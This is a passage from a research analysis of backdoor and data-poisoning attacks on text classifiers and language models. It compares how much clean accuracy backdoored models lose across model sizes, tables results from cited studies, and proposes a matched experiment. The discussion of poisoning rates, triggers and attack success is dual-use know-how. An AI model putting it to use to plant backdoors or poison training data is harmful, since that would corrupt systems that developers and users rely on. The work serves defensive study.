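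None of this shows that a larger model loses less performance on clean inputs. A model that learns a backdoor quickly could lose more of its other abilities than one that learns it slowly, which might lose none.

If a larger model needs a smaller share of poison for the same attack success, its susceptibility could still reduce the damage indirectly, because the attacker can poison less. The gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues are an extreme case, because 250 documents were enough at every model size they tested. Under the scaling law used earlier, the damage from displaced text falls more than sixtyfold from their smallest model to their largest, but both amounts are far too small to measure.

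The answer may therefore depend on whether the experiment fixes the poisoning rate or the attack success rate. A larger model may learn a stronger backdoor at the same poisoning rate, which affects its clean score, and it may need less poison to reach a given success rate. An attacker who can stop poisoning as soon as the backdoor works would care more about the comparison at a fixed success rate, but the studies in the table either fixed the poisoning rate or trained every model on similar data.

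### Clean accuracy in classifiers

The earliest backdoor attacks made image classifiers mislabel any picture with a small patch in it, and most of the early work on text also used classifiers. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, suggest that this may be because a model learns to link a trigger to a fixed label more easily than to a longer output. They describe the usual training goal as the sum of two losses, one for giving clean examples their correct labels and one for giving triggered examples the attacker's label. The first term directly discourages a drop in clean accuracy.

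*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports results for backdoored text classifiers trained at three intensities on SST-2, the film reviews used in earlier experiments, and HSOL, a set of posts labelled for hateful language. The trigger was a word, a sentence or a type of sentence structure. The table gives attack success, then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset and trigger | Conservative training | Moderate training | Aggressive training |
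|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, word | 75 / 93 | 78 / 92 | 100 / 91 |
| SST-2, sentence | 74 / 93 | 90 / 92 | 100 / 91 |
| SST-2, structure | 75 / 92 | 75 / 93 | 75 / 91 |
| HSOL, word | 79 / 95 | 91 / 95 | 100 / 95 |
| HSOL, sentence | 91 / 95 | 98 / 94 | 100 / 95 |
| HSOL, structure | 78 / 95 | 88 / 94 | 100 / 95 |

These figures show how much clean accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, but not the total loss from a backdoor, because they include no unpoisoned control. On SST-2, clean accuracy fell two points as attack success with a word or sentence trigger rose from about 75% to 100%. On HSOL, clean accuracy did not fall with similar increases in attack success.

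Even the two-point loss may be partly due to the aggressive training itself rather than to the stronger backdoor. With the sentence-structure trigger on SST-2, aggressive training didn't raise attack success, but clean accuracy was still one point lower than with conservative training. On the usual test set of 1,821 sentences, two points is about 36 answers, and the unpaired 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points.

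*Can You Hear It?* (2021) compared poisoned and clean classifiers of sound recordings, using an ultrasonic signal as the trigger. In convolutional networks, which are often used for images and sound, the backdoor slightly improved clean accuracy with ten classes but lowered it on the full dataset. In a recurrent network, which processes a recording step by step, the pattern was reversed. The researchers suggest that the poison sometimes helps the model generalise, but since the changes switch direction, they could also be mostly noise.

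On the full dataset, the larger of the two convolutional networks lost somewhat more clean accuracy than the smaller one. This is one of the few comparisons between classifiers of different sizes, and it doesn't support the idea that spare capacity reduces the drop in accuracy.

### Why the two sets of figures are hard to compare

Experiments on classifiers and language models differ in ways that could easily produce a gap between a two-point loss in a classifier and a loss of less than one point in a language model. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that backdoors degrade language models less.

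Generative models and classifiers are hard to compare partly because their poisoning rates differ. Attacks on classifiers often poison several percent of the training examples, while the pretraining experiments poisoned 0.1% of tokens or less. A lower rate can still mean more poison, since 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set is 100 million tokens, over 100 times as much text as the entire SST-2 training set. It is unclear whether a fair comparison should match the rate, the number of poisoned examples or the attack success, and each choice could give a different answer.

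The number of tasks also matters. A sentiment classifier has one task, so any loss of ability appears in its score, but a language model has many, and averaging their scores can hide a loss in one of them. If a backdoor lowered accuracy by two points in one of the 57 subjects in MMLU and didn't affect the others, the average over subjects would fall by only 0.035 points. Testing each task separately avoids this, but some tasks can then seem to get worse by chance. With 20 independent tasks and the usual 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a significant loss even if the model has lost no ability.

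Classifier studies report accuracy, while many studies of generative models report perplexity, and there is no fixed way to convert one to the other. The units used for perplexity can also change the conclusion. In the OPT experiments, poison raised generation perplexity by 0.37 points in the smallest model, 0.27 in the middle one and 0.23 in the largest, so the effect seems to shrink by more than a third as the models grow. In nats per token, the increases are 0.093, 0.089 and 0.086, which is nearly constant. The larger models started from a lower perplexity, so a similar proportional increase was fewer points.

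Lost training data could serve as a common unit. For a language model trained on 100 billion tokens, the scaling law implies that an increase of 0.01 nats in loss does as much harm as removing about 13% of the tokens. For a classifier, a researcher could train clean models on smaller and smaller subsets of the dataset until their accuracy fell by as much as the backdoored model's. Expressing each backdoor's harm as an equivalent share of lost data would put both losses on a scale related to what the model had learned, though a film-review dataset would still not be equivalent to a sample of the web.

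### A comparison above chance

Where both models have accuracy scores, a simpler adjustment is to divide the loss by the baseline's margin over guessing:

$$\text{share lost}=\frac{a_{\text{baseline}}-a_{\text{poisoned}}}{a_{\text{baseline}}-c}.$$

Here $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. For the SST-2 classifier with a word trigger, the baseline is the conservatively trained model, because there is no clean control. For Qwen3, $c$ is 35%, the average over three benchmarks with four options and two with two.

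| Model | Baseline (%) | Guessing (%) | Change (points) | Share of margin lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 classifier, aggressive training | 93 | 50 | −2 | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 13B reward model, 10% poison | 76.6 | 50 | −1.4 | 5.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, MMLU | 52.5 | 25 | −2.0 | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, 0.1% poison | 58.3 | 35 | +0.2 | none (gain of 0.9%) |

The pretrained Qwen3 model has the best measured result, but its interval overlaps with the SST-2 classifier's. Again assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 points between training runs, the Qwen3 model's interval runs from a loss of 0.8 points, or 3.5% of its margin, to a gain of 1.2 points. The classifier's interval runs from a loss of 0.6% of its margin to a loss of 8.7%. The smaller Qwen3 models probably have margins no larger than the pretrained model's, and the only published result for them is that their scores stayed within one point.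 A one-point loss from a margin of 23.3 points would be 4.3%, almost the same as the classifier's loss.

This calculation makes several generous assumptions. It treats losing the same percentage of the margin as equally serious on every benchmark, although the last few correct answers on SST-2 may be much harder to get than the first few on HellaSwag. The classifier's baseline already has a backdoor, so the backdoor's full effect could be larger or smaller. The Llama 2 chat model's loss includes any effect fine-tuning would have had without a backdoor, and the Qwen3 average includes many models in which the attack rarely worked. Because of these differences, the table can't rank the two kinds of model, and the apparent advantage of generative models is within the uncertainty.

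Reward models may offer the closest existing link between classifiers and generative models. A reward model that chooses the better of two answers is in effect a classifier, but Rando and Tramèr built theirs from the same Llama 2 family as the language models they trained with it. The backdoor was harder to get into the language models, but this is weak evidence about which kind loses more performance. The researchers measured accuracy for the reward models and harmlessness scores for the language models, and the poison reached the language models only through the reward model.

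### Reasons to expect a difference

A backdoor may degrade a large model less than a small one because it takes up a smaller share of the model's capacity. A rule such as "switch language after this string" should need about the same number of parameters in any model. If it needs a million, the rule takes up 0.17% of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.025% of one with 4 billion. The share of poisoned text can also fall as training sets grow, at least for backdoors that need only a fixed number of examples.

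The argument that larger models have spare capacity for a backdoor is weaker than it looks, because developers usually train them on more text, which uses the additional parameters. A backdoor may still displace something useful, though it should displace a smaller share of the model. It also isn't clear that storing the backdoor causes most of the damage. In the fine-tuning experiments, changes to the answer format and forgetting of other tasks seemed to matter more, and a larger model can suffer from both.

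Kandpal and colleagues argue that language models are harder to backdoor than classifiers. An attacker who targets a classifier knows its task and how the user will run it. A language model can do any task that a user can describe in a prompt, so the attacker has to meet three conditions. The backdoor must work however the user words the target task, clean accuracy on that task must not fall, and the model must do no worse at anything else, which is a condition that has no equivalent for a classifier.

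This is a strong argument about the attacker's task, but it doesn't establish how large the loss will be. A model with more tasks can get worse in more places, but its average loss across them may still be smaller than a classifier's loss on its single task. Kandpal and colleagues found large losses on other tasks in their biggest model, but they had no control for ordinary fine-tuning and didn't train a classifier with the same backdoor. A broad pretraining mixture may avoid most of these losses because it keeps training the model's other abilities while the model learns the backdoor.

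The two positions may therefore apply to different attacks. When poison is spread thinly through pretraining data, the clean data dilutes it and the rest of the training is unchanged. Fine-tuning on one narrow task has neither advantage, and preserving the model's other abilities is hardest there.

### The experiment that would settle it

None of the studies discussed here trained classifiers and generative models with the same backdoor under matched conditions, though such an experiment would be fairly simple to design.

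Researchers could take one family of pretrained models at four or more sizes. They would turn each model into a classifier by adding an output layer for the labels, and separately into a generative model that writes the label as text. Both would train on the same examples of the target task with the same trigger. A third version would also train on a broad set of other instructions, to separate the effect of generating text from the effect of having many tasks to preserve. Each version would need a control trained on unpoisoned data.

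The researchers should run the experiment once at a fixed poisoning rate and again with the rate adjusted so that every model reaches the same attack success rate, say 95%. They could then compare the models' accuracy on the same clean questions, so the results would be in the same unit. For the generative models, they would also measure perplexity on clean text and performance on unrelated tasks.

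Training enough models is the main expense. With $n$ models in each group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the difference between a classifier's drop in score and a generative model's has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma$ is again 0.5 points and the benchmark is large enough to make sampling error negligible, detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability takes eight models per group. Comparing one classifier and one generative version, each with a control, would therefore take 32 fine-tuned models at every size. This is affordable for models of up to a few billion parameters, but many laboratories could not afford it at 70 billion.

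Researchers could test the question about size alone with less compute by measuring clean perplexity on the models of five sizes that Zhang and colleagues planned to release. The test would still be rough, with only one control at each size, but it would cover a tenfold range of sizes in models all trained on the same amount of text.
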